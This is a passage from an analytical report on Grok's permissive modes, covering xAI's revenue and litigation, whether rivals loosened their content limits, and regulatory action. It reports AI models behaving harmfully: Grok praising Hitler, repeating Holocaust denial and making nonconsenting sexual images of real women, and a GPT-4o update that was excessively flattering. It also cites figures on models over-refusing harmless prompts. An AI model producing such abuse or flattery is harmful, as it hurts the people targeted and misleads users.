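The first two rows are more relevant to Grok. Revenue in the quarter that included the image craze was almost the same as six months earlier, even though xAI had added millions of Grok users. The filing's segment total combines subscriptions with advertising on X, so subscriptions may have grown while advertising shrank, and the first quarter is usually weak for advertising. Either way, the extra attention did not visibly raise total revenue. SpaceX reported an operating loss of $2.47 billion for the AI segment in that quarter, after a loss of $6.36 billion in 2025.

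Popularity can be expensive, because every reply uses computing power and the users who talk longest cost the most to serve. When a customer asked Musk for more Grok Bot usage in November, he replied that the cost of serving it had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". Agents need far more computing power than companions do, but the same problem applies to any product designed for long conversations. xAI could also rent the machines to someone else. Osmonbekov reported Musk as saying that SpaceX aims to split its computing power equally between its own products and its tenants, and that contracts were renewing at higher prices. An extra hour of conversation with Ani therefore pays only if it brings in more from subscriptions or advertising than xAI could earn by renting out the computing power.

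### Sexual content and insults

Most of the evidence for demand concerns sexual content. xAI rewrote its labelling rules for it, built companions around it and charged for some of it. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in early 2023, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for existing customers within weeks. The adult mode that OpenAI announced in 2025 was also meant for erotica.

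Harassment and humour together made up only about a tenth of the prompts that Bobek and colleagues collected from the public reply bot. But people who want abuse may use the Unhinged voice mode or Bad Rudi instead. SpaceX described the harsher modes in its filing but did not report their user numbers or revenue.

xAI's own product decisions give a weak hint. The company dropped "fun mode" and toned down Bad Rudi, while it added more companions and an image generator that makes nudes. A company that had found insults to be good business would probably have gone the other way. But it kept both the Unhinged mode and Bad Rudi, and complaints from parents could explain the toning down without any lack of demand.

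The image craze spans both headings, because undressing a real woman without her agreement is both sexual and hostile. Millions of such pictures are strong evidence that people will ask for sexual humiliation when it is free and takes one sentence, but weaker evidence that they will pay for it. X restricted the tool to paying users, and critics accused the company of making money from abuse. The number of people who subscribed to keep using the tool could show whether people will pay, but neither X nor xAI has published it.

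### Lawsuits

SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, as Zeff and Dave (2026) reported in *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The reserve covers the whole company, not just Grok, and only some of it could relate to complaints about sexualised images.

The figure had fallen to $354 million by SpaceX's first quarterly filing, in August (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists the disputes behind the company's legal costs: privacy claims in California, patent cases in Texas and elsewhere, content moderation in Europe and the United States, and Grok's deepfakes. The drop does not necessarily mean that the risk from Grok has shrunk, because SpaceX may have paid some of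 the claims.

Such a reserve can also be too low. It includes only losses that are "probable and reasonably estimable", so a lawsuit in its early stages may add nothing to it, even if the company eventually pays a large sum. The victims' lawsuits over the January images were still undecided in the summer.

SuperGrok, xAI's main subscription, cost $30 a month in 2025, or $360 a year. Even if xAI's permissive modes caused the entire $354 million in legal costs, just under a million people subscribing for a year would cover it, before the cost of serving them. That is fewer than one in a hundred of Grok's users in March 2026. The calculation assumes that those people would not have subscribed without the permissive modes, which nobody outside the company can check. But it does show that legal costs on this scale wouldn't by themselves make permissiveness unprofitable for a company with Grok's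 reach.

The deepfakes are the only Grok output that Swift names among the disputes. Insulting a religion or an ethnic group rarely gives anyone in the United States grounds to sue, so hostile language probably costs xAI less in court than images do. Regulators abroad pose a different risk. The Jerusalem Post quotes SpaceX's warning that inquiries could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past".

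Investors showed little concern. xAI raised $20 billion in early January 2026, while the image scandal was growing. A month later SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, and the June share offering raised $75 billion. These investors were mostly buying data centres and rockets, so they may have disliked Grok's output but decided it didn't matter much.

### Departures

Most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March 2026, according to a shareholder group's letter described in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Musk wrote in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour had announced their departures in early December, before the image craze.

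One former employee blamed the departures on disillusionment with Grok's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards, and a second said there was no safety at xAI at all. But The Decoder also reports a different complaint, that the company was stuck catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic without producing anything fundamentally new. Several of those who left used money from the SpaceX merger to start their own companies, which they might have done anyway. Musk said he had let some people go to make the company faster.

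Devin Kim, who worked on the later stages of Grok's training, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders. Mullick (2026) reported in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* that Kim had warned of weak safeguards that could lead to discriminatory behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction. Kim mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left, and accuses him of putting rapid development ahead of safety. If that is accurate, some of Grok's weak limits came from haste, not from a plan to sell a ruder assistant.

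Losing researchers may harm xAI most, because the July 2025 figures suggest that better models bring in more money than less filtered modes. Any estimate of how much of that loss is due to permissiveness is a guess.

### Government and business customers

The clearest case of a sale lost over hostile output, though one of the smallest, involved the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the GSA had been preparing to offer Grok to agencies and withdrew the offer after the posts about Hitler. Staff involved believed the posts were the reason.

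The setback was short. On 25 September, 11 weeks after the posts, GSA (2025) announced an agreement that gives agencies access to Grok until March 2027, with xAI engineers to help install it. The price was 42 cents per agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025), while OpenAI charged a dollar a year. At those prices, xAI had lost almost no revenue. Companies offer such terms in the hope that agencies will come to depend on the product and pay more later, so the setback hurt xAI mainly by delaying its pursuit of that business by a few months.

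The Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million on 14 July 2025, six days after Grok posted praise of Hitler, alongside contracts with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials had presumably chosen the companies before the posts, but they neither dropped xAI nor delayed the announcement. The Defense Department added Grok to its unclassified AI hub early in 2026, and in May xAI became one of seven companies cleared to supply its classified networks.

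US government agencies are allowed to use Grok but have not used it much. Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) examined the government's 2025 inventory of AI uses, which named a supplier in more than 400 cases.

| Supplier | Identified federal uses |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, including Microsoft Copilot | 234 |
| Google | 33 |
| Anthropic | 26 |
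| xAI | 3 |

The inventory's three xAI entries were limited tests or pilots at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission. Reuters describes staff at two other agencies using Grok to draft documents or post to social media, so three may be a slight undercount. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and most national security work, and many agencies left the supplier's name blank.

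The comparison with OpenAI exaggerates Grok's failure. Copilot comes from Microsoft, whose software most agencies already use, and Grok had been available to them for only about three months by the end of 2025. Grok is also far behind Google and Anthropic, which are fairer comparisons, although both had been selling to the government for longer.

People gave Reuters reasons other than hostile output for avoiding Grok. A Pentagon source said that engineers at its research agency, DARPA, preferred Claude or Gemini partly because Grok was "just not the best model out there". The Department of Veterans Affairs turned down a Grok-based product in April 2026 because it didn't meet the department's requirements, according to a person familiar with the bid. The head of a business software company suspected that Grok's security was weak. Buyers may be reluctant to mention embarrassment, and a model's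 reputation can influence how good people think it is. But poor quality would explain the low numbers even without the "MechaHitler" episode.

Few employees of private companies used Grok either. Netskope, which monitors how its corporate customers use AI, found that Grok's share had fallen from a peak of five in every 1,000 users to two, and that Grok users spent less than half as much time on it as ChatGPT users spent on ChatGPT. Reuters, which reported the figures, does not say when the peak came. If the decline began in July 2025 or January 2026, that would strengthen the case that the scandals caused it.

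The autumn figures for Grok Bot suggest that quality and usefulness matter more than permissiveness. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said businesses were its fastest-growing customer group, using it for IT, sales, marketing and engineering. The consumer app still had its harsher modes, so these businesses were evidently willing to buy from a company that sells them, provided the product they bought was useful and kept those modes out of the workplace.

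### Smaller sellers

Smaller companies should be a cleaner test, because fewer people would choose them for X's audience or for Musk, but they publish very little. Venice said in January 2025, when it launched its own cryptocurrency, that it had more than 450,000 registered users and about 50,000 daily users. That is respectable for a start-up less than a year old, but tiny beside ChatGPT. Venice also sells privacy, so its users may have come for that rather than for the lack of filters.

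Gab's chatbots would be the most informative case, because Gab advertises the freedom to insult and does not offer pornography, but no comparable figures for them appear to be public. Makers of uncensored downloadable models usually charge nothing, and download counts don't show whether users are novelists or people who want racist jokes. If many people chose an assistant mainly because it would insult others, at least one of these specialists would probably have grown large by now, although Grok may have taken most of those customers first.

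## Have rival companies lowered their floors?

No large company is on record as lowering its limits on hostile output because it was losing customers to Grok. Grok's rivals have loosened other limits since 2023, mainly on political questions, and OpenAI planned to loosen its limits on erotica. Google and Meta have also permitted some hostile content, though neither seems to have been reacting to Grok.

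A looser limit on hostile content counts as competitive erosion only if the company loosened it in response to a more permissive competitor's actual or expected gains. That motive is hard to establish, because a company is unlikely to say publicly that it allows more abuse to keep up with xAI. Without leaked documents, outsiders have to rely on the timing of the change, which competitors the company compares itself with, and whether another cause would explain the change equally well. An unannounced change in training might not appear in the published rules.

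### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI came closest to following xAI with its plan to offer erotica in ChatGPT. In August 2025, a few weeks after xAI released its flirtatious companion Ani, the video journalist Cleo Abram asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to name a decision that had been best for the world but not for winning. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* recounts that he said some short-term moves would "really juice growth or revenue" but conflict with the company's long-term goals, and admitted that they sometimes tempted him. Pressed for an example, he answered, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." When Abram remarked that one would probably increase the time people spent on ChatGPT, he replied, "Apparently, it does."

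OpenAI's chief executive didn't name a product, but Ani was the obvious one. If he meant Ani, he had noticed that a competitor's sexual companion held users' attention, and he saw copying it as a temptation to resist.

On 14 October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had made the assistant restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and now had better tools to handle that risk. When critics objected, he wrote that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the change to the rules for R-rated films, a comparison Musk later made for Grok Imagine. Altman also said OpenAI would still bar content that harms others, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The investor Mark Cuban predicted that the age checks would fail and that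 parents would keep their children off ChatGPT, costing OpenAI business.

OpenAI missed the December date, and on 10 March Ekpotu (2026) reported in *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* that the company had postponed the launch a second time. A spokesman quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality, but still believed in "treating adults like adults". About two weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely.

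The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on that report, describes several problems. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers struggled to make the models produce it reliably. When trained on data that included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes of bestiality and incest, which were hard to filter out. Advisers worried about unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". At least eight lawsuits already alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. OpenAI also planned to estimate ages with software instead of checking identity documents, and in internal tests the software misjudged about one user in ten. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

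Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* also reports that investors were "spooked" after Grok generated sexual images of children and, even after xAI's fix, continued to undress people without their consent. If that is right, Grok's output made a rival less willing to loosen its limits.

It is hard to say how much the scandal contributed. OpenAI missed its first launch date before the image craze peaked, and the technical failures and lawsuits were unrelated to xAI. In *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means*, Gus Hurwitz, a technology policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he would look at the retreat first as a business decision, like OpenAI's closure of its video app Sora the same week. Another analyst pointed to growing public pressure over children's safety and mental health. Grok's scandal probably weakened an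 already poor case for the product.

Competition may still have helped prompt the plan. Altman announced it amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, according to Axios. But OpenAI was considering adult content well before Ani existed. In February 2025, it wrote that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after it first published its behaviour rules in May 2024, and that it was exploring the idea. 404 Media reported that people had used chatbots for erotic role-play for years, whether or not the terms of service allowed it.

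The more basic reason not to treat adult mode as a floor lowered by competition is that it concerned erotica, not abuse. OpenAI had promised a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn, so the feature would not have lowered the company's stated floor on hostile content.

OpenAI does not seem to have revived the plan. In early September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the plan still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. OpenAI has meanwhile tightened other limits, though none of these changes is mainly about insults. It added principles for users under 18 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). In August 2026 it began moving every user it identified as a minor to a version that avoids romantic language, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). EconoTimes'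 *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) describes a further round in late October, which will limit how ChatGPT reconstructs past mass attacks.

Other large companies also held back. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said later in October 2025 that Microsoft would not build chatbots for erotica. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, responded to Altman's announcement by saying that AI romance was more worrying than erotica and that the whole area was hard to handle responsibly.

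Home video is a well-known precedent for the more permissive product winning. Axios notes that VHS beat Betamax partly because Sony restricted adult recordings on Betamax. But a household usually bought one video format, whereas someone can use ChatGPT for work and another app for erotica. The futurist Tracey Follows told Axios that big companies would leave the market for erotica to smaller, more entrepreneurial ones. It would then be a niche market, and the big companies would not be racing to compete in it.

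### OpenAI's rules on hate and abuse

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how it wants its models to behave. Each rule has a level of authority that determines who can override it, so comparing versions shows whether OpenAI has weakened a rule even if the wording hasn't changed.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec barred models from producing hateful content about protected groups, including slurs, insults and dehumanising language (OpenAI, 2025). A separate rule barred gratuitous abuse of individuals. The wording of both rules had hardly changed by 27 October 2025, but OpenAI had by then split the spec's top level of authority in two (OpenAI, 2025).

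| Rule | Who could override it in February 2025 | Who could override it in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No hateful content about protected groups | Not developers or users | Nobody, including OpenAI through a system prompt |
| No erotica or extreme gore | Not developers or users | OpenAI only, for particular products or users |
| No gratuitous abuse of individuals | Developers and users | Developers and users |

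OpenAI made erotica easier to switch on, but it also stopped its own system prompts from overriding its rule against hate. It put that rule at the strictest level three and a half months after Grok praised Hitler, which it would have had little reason to do if it had been preparing to match Grok on hostile content. OpenAI could still rewrite the document that contains the rule.

The abuse rule is much weaker. A user can switch it off by explicitly asking for abuse, provided the request breaks no other rule, which makes it a default rather than a floor. In OpenAI's examples, the model should roast a professor who describes himself as short and balding, but refuse to write taunts about a gay schoolmate. It should write a flatmate advertisement that excludes parents, but not one that excludes white people. The rule gives little protection to a stranger whom a user wants insulted for something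 other than a protected characteristic, although OpenAI's rules on privacy and illegal conduct may cover some cases.

OpenAI doesn't advertise this permission, which was already in place in February 2025, before Grok's companions and Hitler posts. It could in principle have been a reaction to Grok's launch in 2023, but Grok then had a small, paying audience. OpenAI says it aims to give users as much freedom as it safely can.

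Some of the smaller changes between the two versions mostly affect the model's manner, though they look like loosening. In February, the model simply refused the request for taunts. By October, it still refused but also offered to suggest jokes that put nobody down. OpenAI also narrowed the exception for depicting hateful material by requiring the model to depict it from an objective point of view. Both versions let the model translate or summarise certain offensive text that a user supplies, because the user already has it.

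In the document, OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who impose "overly restrictive rules" on their users will be "less competitive in an open market". The sentence concerns companies that build products on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI presumably believes that ChatGPT faces the same market. That is some evidence for the pressure that the erosion argument assumes. However, no developer can switch off the hate rule.

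The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, reorganised the company's guidance around five values, one of which is minimising harm (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. He judged the two versions similar in practice, but regretted that OpenAI had dropped a section telling its models to love humanity. That section never determined whether the model would write slurs, though losing it might make the assistant a little colder.

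These are statements of intent, and OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its products did not yet fully follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their makers' written specifications, reports significant gaps. Its examples include an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The Model Spec is therefore good evidence of OpenAI's policy but weaker evidence of what ChatGPT writes.

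### Anthropic, Google and Meta

In January 2026, **Anthropic** replaced its 2023 list of separate principles with a long constitution that explains its reasons and relies more on the model's judgement. The earlier list included instructions to prefer the least racist and sexist answer. The constitution's short set of absolute prohibitions covers things like weapons of mass destruction and sexual material involving children, but not hateful content. Claude is supposed to weigh the harm of an insult against other considerations, and users can ask it for profanity or brutal criticism of their own work.

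On paper, this change moves from a rule towards discretion and might count as erosion, but Anthropic's usage policy, which binds customers, still forbids hateful content. Claude also refused about half of all requests in Kanke's 2026 test of bad arguments, while Grok refused almost none. Anthropic says it made the change because a model that understands why a rule exists will handle new situations better. The company also sells largely to businesses, few of which want an assistant that insults people.

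One fixed protection in Claude's constitution is that a business building on Claude cannot instruct it to demean users in ways they would not want. That would rule out a character like Bad Rudi if the user hadn't asked for it, but it doesn't cover third parties.

**Google** gives developers adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous material. In September 2024 it stopped applying them by default to new Gemini models, saying that developers could choose the settings that suited them. Developers could already turn the filters down, so only the default changed. Google's own Gemini app kept its guidelines against threats, bullying and malicious attacks on people or groups.

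Grok is an unlikely cause, since xAI did not open its models to outside developers until that autumn. Google was mainly competing for developers with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it may well have worried about losing customers to them because its filters blocked harmless requests. If so, competition did weaken a default, but the pressure did not come from a permissive assistant.

**Meta** had the lowest written standard known at any of these companies. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal document of more than 200 pages on what Meta's chatbots were allowed to do. It prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. One example of an acceptable answer was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The document also allowed romantic or sensual conversation with children.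 Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had raised.

The racial exception meant that Meta's rules allowed hostile output on request, at a company with billions of users and no reputation for edgy chatbots. It is not evidence that Meta lowered its floor, because no earlier version of the rules is public for comparison. The extracts do not include a reason for the exception. Reuters separately reported that in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious with digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. This pressure resembles competitive erosion, but it came before xAI had any companions, when the successful product in that market was Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Zuckerberg's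 complaint was also about dull companions, and nobody has shown that it led to the rule on race.

Meta is the clearest example of a company measuring itself against Grok. When it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it wrote that they showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok did, and half as often as the previous Llama. It presented this as an achievement. A much larger company was therefore treating Grok as a standard worth meeting on political balance, though the comparison did not cover insults.

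### Do newer models refuse less?

Tests of successive models could show whether companies have loosened their limits without changing their written rules. But few studies repeat the same prompts over several years, and most count all refusals together, so they cannot show how often models refuse requests for abusive output.

The results are mixed. In March and June 2023, before Grok existed, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same 100 sensitive questions to two OpenAI models. The share that GPT-4 answered fell from 21 per cent to 5 per cent, while the share that GPT-3.5 answered rose from 2 per cent to 8 per cent.

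Companies have since reported fewer refusals. Anthropic wrote in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45 per cent fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. Meta reported that Llama 4 declined fewer than 2 per cent of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7 per cent for Llama 3.3. Both companies chose what to count, and Anthropic used its own standard for which refusals were unnecessary. It could have reduced those refusals without lowering its floor.

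A report from Google is more worrying because it measures how often answers broke the rules. In 2025 the company found that Gemini 2.5 Flash violated its content guidelines more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash, by about 4 percentage points on text prompts and nearly 10 on prompts with images. Google attributed this partly to false alarms in its automated scoring and partly to the newer model following instructions more faithfully, including ones it should have declined. The published totals do not show how much of the increase involved hate or harassment.

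GPT-5 refused more than the older GPT-4o on the refusal test that Nous Research ran in August 2025. If competition from Grok had been pushing rivals to loosen their limits, OpenAI should have shown some sign of it, because it has the most users to lose. That pressure may have been weak, since ChatGPT's audience was many times Grok's. Axios put it at 900 million people a week in March 2026.

### Other reasons to loosen

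Complaints about excessive refusals explain much of the loosening. Early safety training often taught models to react to alarming words regardless of meaning. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed this in 2023 with 250 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, running with its recommended system prompt, refused 38 per cent of them outright. A company that fixes such mistakes will refuse less, and advertise this, without permitting more abuse. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, still open with a promise to maximise helpfulness and freedom while ensuring safety.

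Safeguards have also become more precise. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI began training models to judge whether an answer would be safe instead of whether the request sounded bad. A model trained this way can give a partial answer where an older one would have refused. The newer sample answers in the Model Spec, which decline the taunts but offer harmless jokes, fit that approach.

Competition and better engineering can both contribute to the same change. A company may fix false refusals because it fears losing customers. But if its assistant still refuses truly abusive requests as reliably as before, competition has improved the product without lowering its floor.

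Political pressure is hard to separate from competition, because both Musk and the American government complained about "woke" assistants. On 23 July 2025, about two weeks after Grok praised Hitler, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models' answers. The order cites the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, evidently Google's Gemini, which produced such pictures in early 2024.

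The order covers federal purchases, not sales to the public. It doesn't require a model to insult anyone, and developers can comply partly by disclosing their system prompts and specifications. It could still have encouraged a cautious supplier to drop rules that protect particular groups, for fear of appearing partisan. But OpenAI, which sells to the government, had its rule against hate at the strictest level three months after the order.

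Much of the loosening on political subjects came before the order. In February 2025, OpenAI committed itself to "intellectual freedom" in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, promising to let people explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions". Meta had relaxed its rules on hateful posts on Facebook and Instagram in January. Zuckerberg cited the recent election as a cultural turning point, and Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with a system of user notes modelled on X's. Here a rival did copy a Musk company, but in moderating a social network rather than an AI assistant. Companies may have wanted to please the incoming administration, satisfy users or copy X, and the dates alone don't show which of these motives mattered.

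### Did xAI raise its own floor?

xAI has tightened Grok after every major scandal, usually by correcting the particular failure that had attracted attention. Some of these corrections lasted only days, and others applied to only one of its products.

| Episode | What xAI tightened | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "White genocide" replies, May 2025 | Published its prompts, promised reviews of edits and round-the-clock monitoring | A faulty update reached the reply bot in July and ran for 16 hours |
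| Praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Deleted the instructions it blamed, added monitoring and checks before release | Restored the permission to be politically incorrect in at least one prompt within about a week |
| Bad Rudi, July 2025 | Toned the character down | Kept it in the app |
| Undressed images, January 2026 | Barred the reply bot from showing real people in revealing clothes | Left its app and website looser, and sexual deepfakes were still appearing in June |

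xAI's January restriction never amounted to a content floor. It made it harder to publicly undress strangers in images, but it covered only the reply bot and did nothing about verbal abuse, such as the vulgar roasts two months later.

xAI also loosened some limits while it was repairing others, releasing its companions and the Spicy image mode within weeks of the Hitler posts. Over its first three years Grok became more permissive about sex, while its limits on hostile text rose and fell with xAI's edits to its prompts.

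There is some evidence of a lasting improvement in how Grok handles Nazism. No outbreak on the scale of July 2025 has followed, and Grok did well on the subject in Timoneda's test. But that test did not cover the reply bot, which in November 2025 had repeated a claim made by Holocaust deniers. Kanke's results suggest that there is barely a floor for milder abuse.

xAI's more recent releases may be stricter. It announced safety upgrades with Grok 4.7 in September 2026, when it was trying to win business customers whose other options were mostly more restrained. If those upgrades also apply to the reply bot and the Unhinged voice mode, competition will have helped to raise the floor of the company that set out to undercut everyone else's.

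## What holds a content floor in place when the seller does not want one?

A company that would rather not limit hostile output may do so anyway if outsiders put enough pressure on it. In the two-company example, that pressure makes dropping a floor less attractive. Since July 2025, governments, victims, app stores and customers have all put pressure on xAI, and so far Grok's images have changed more than its text. The fastest results seem to have come from those who could cut off access to Grok within days. The main British and European cases could lead to large penalties, but neither had reached a decision by early December 2026.

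### Turkey, Poland and France

On 9 July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts about Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Yaman Akdeniz, who teaches internet law in Istanbul, said the authorities had listed about 50 posts. The order hid those posts from people in Turkey but did not require xAI to change the bot. xAI had already switched off the bot's text replies at about 1 am Turkish time that day, before the court acted, so the order can't explain the shutdown. There is also no sign that it affected what Grok wrote later.

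Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, announced the same day, also after the shutdown, that he would report Grok to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for the largest online platforms. The Commission questioned X about the antisemitic posts later in 2025, but it does not appear to have issued a decision on the Polish complaint.

France had a stronger legal basis for acting against text, because denying the Holocaust has been a crime there since 1990. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over suspected manipulation of its algorithms when Grok generated its claim about the Auschwitz gas chambers in November 2025. They added that reply, and later the sexual deepfakes, to the case. Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, and prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend, and the prosecutors' office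 said it could continue the investigation without him. Le Monde reported in March that prosecutors suspected him of encouraging the deepfake scandal to raise X's value.

Executives can be charged personally in a criminal case, which may worry them more than a fine that shareholders pay. But the French investigation led to no known change in Grok's text.

### Blocking the whole service

Three Southeast Asian governments blocked Grok entirely during the image scandal: Indonesia on 10 January 2026, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. All three restored access within about three weeks. The Philippines did so on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove certain tools, and Malaysia on 23 January, citing new safety measures.

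On 14 January, X announced its restriction on undressing real people. The first two blocks may have contributed, but so may other events that week. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, had raised the possibility of banning X, a British regulator had opened an investigation, and California's attorney general announced another on the day of the change. Nobody outside the company can say which of these mattered most.

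The Philippine block is easier to interpret because it came after X's announcement and ended only when xAI offered more. However, a promise to a regulator doesn't establish what the product does, and CBS News found on 26 January that people could still use Grok to undress others without their consent.

### Britain's investigation and its gap

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires social networks to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to remove such content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

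The UK's Online Safety Act was written with social networks in mind and covers chatbots only in part. Ofcom (2026) said in February that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it interacts only with its user, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it doesn't cover everything the chatbot makes. Ofcom concluded that it could investigate the spread of Grok's images on X but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app. The company could therefore be penalised under the Act for an image @grok posted under a woman's photograph, but not for the same image if a user made it privately in the app.

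Parliament had partly covered the gap with a criminal offence. From 6 February 2026, anyone in Britain who creates an intimate image of another person without consent, or asks for one, commits a crime. But that offence is aimed mainly at the person typing the request. Privacy law may be a more direct way to hold the model's maker responsible. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is investigating both X and xAI, including whether they built in safeguards against harmful uses of people's personal data. In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian law.

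Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026). In October the regulator narrowed its case to illegal content and complaint handling. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records one change that X made because of the inquiry, which was to close a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom noted that this fault had little to do with the Grok reports that started the investigation. The same week, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters tests in which Grok still made sexualised pictures of people even when told they had not consented.

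Ofcom obtained separate promises from X on hostile text. In May, X told Ofcom (2026) that it would review British users' reports of illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 per cent of them within 48. Figueiredo (2026), in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*, reported that these promises were not part of the Grok case. X met its targets in the first quarterly report, though Ofcom still doubted how effectively it removed the content. Even if removal improves, faster review can remove a hostile reply only if it is illegal, which most insults are not, and only after somebody reports it, by which time the target may already have seen it.

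### The European Commission's undecided case

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The DSA requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to identify the serious risks they create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two questions about Grok: whether X properly reduced risks such as the spread of illegal sexual images and violence against women, and whether it sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding Grok's features to the network.

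X looks vulnerable on the second question. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle found no mention of Grok as a risk in X's three annual risk reports, one of which classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. X could answer that Grok is a separate service, but that would be hard to maintain because Grok replies to people inside X.

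Vergnolle was still treating the case as undecided on 3 December, and the Commission does not appear to have published even preliminary findings. Ten months is not especially long by its standards. The preliminary findings it announced against Meta that same day, over scam advertisements, came in proceedings opened in April 2024. Meta can now examine the file and reply before any final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Grok case took as long as Meta's to reach the preliminary stage, it would get there in the autumn of 2028, after several more versions of the model had been released.

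X has received one DSA fine, of €120 million in December 2025. Regulators found its paid blue checkmarks deceptive (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The case also concerned transparency, but not anything Grok produced. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency duties and giving researchers access to data (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). Better access might make it easier to count hostile replies.

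X is asking an EU court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate accused the Commission of overreaching. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend its decision. A much larger fine over Grok would presumably provoke a stronger reaction, and officials in Brussels will know that when they decide.

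### The ban on nudification tools

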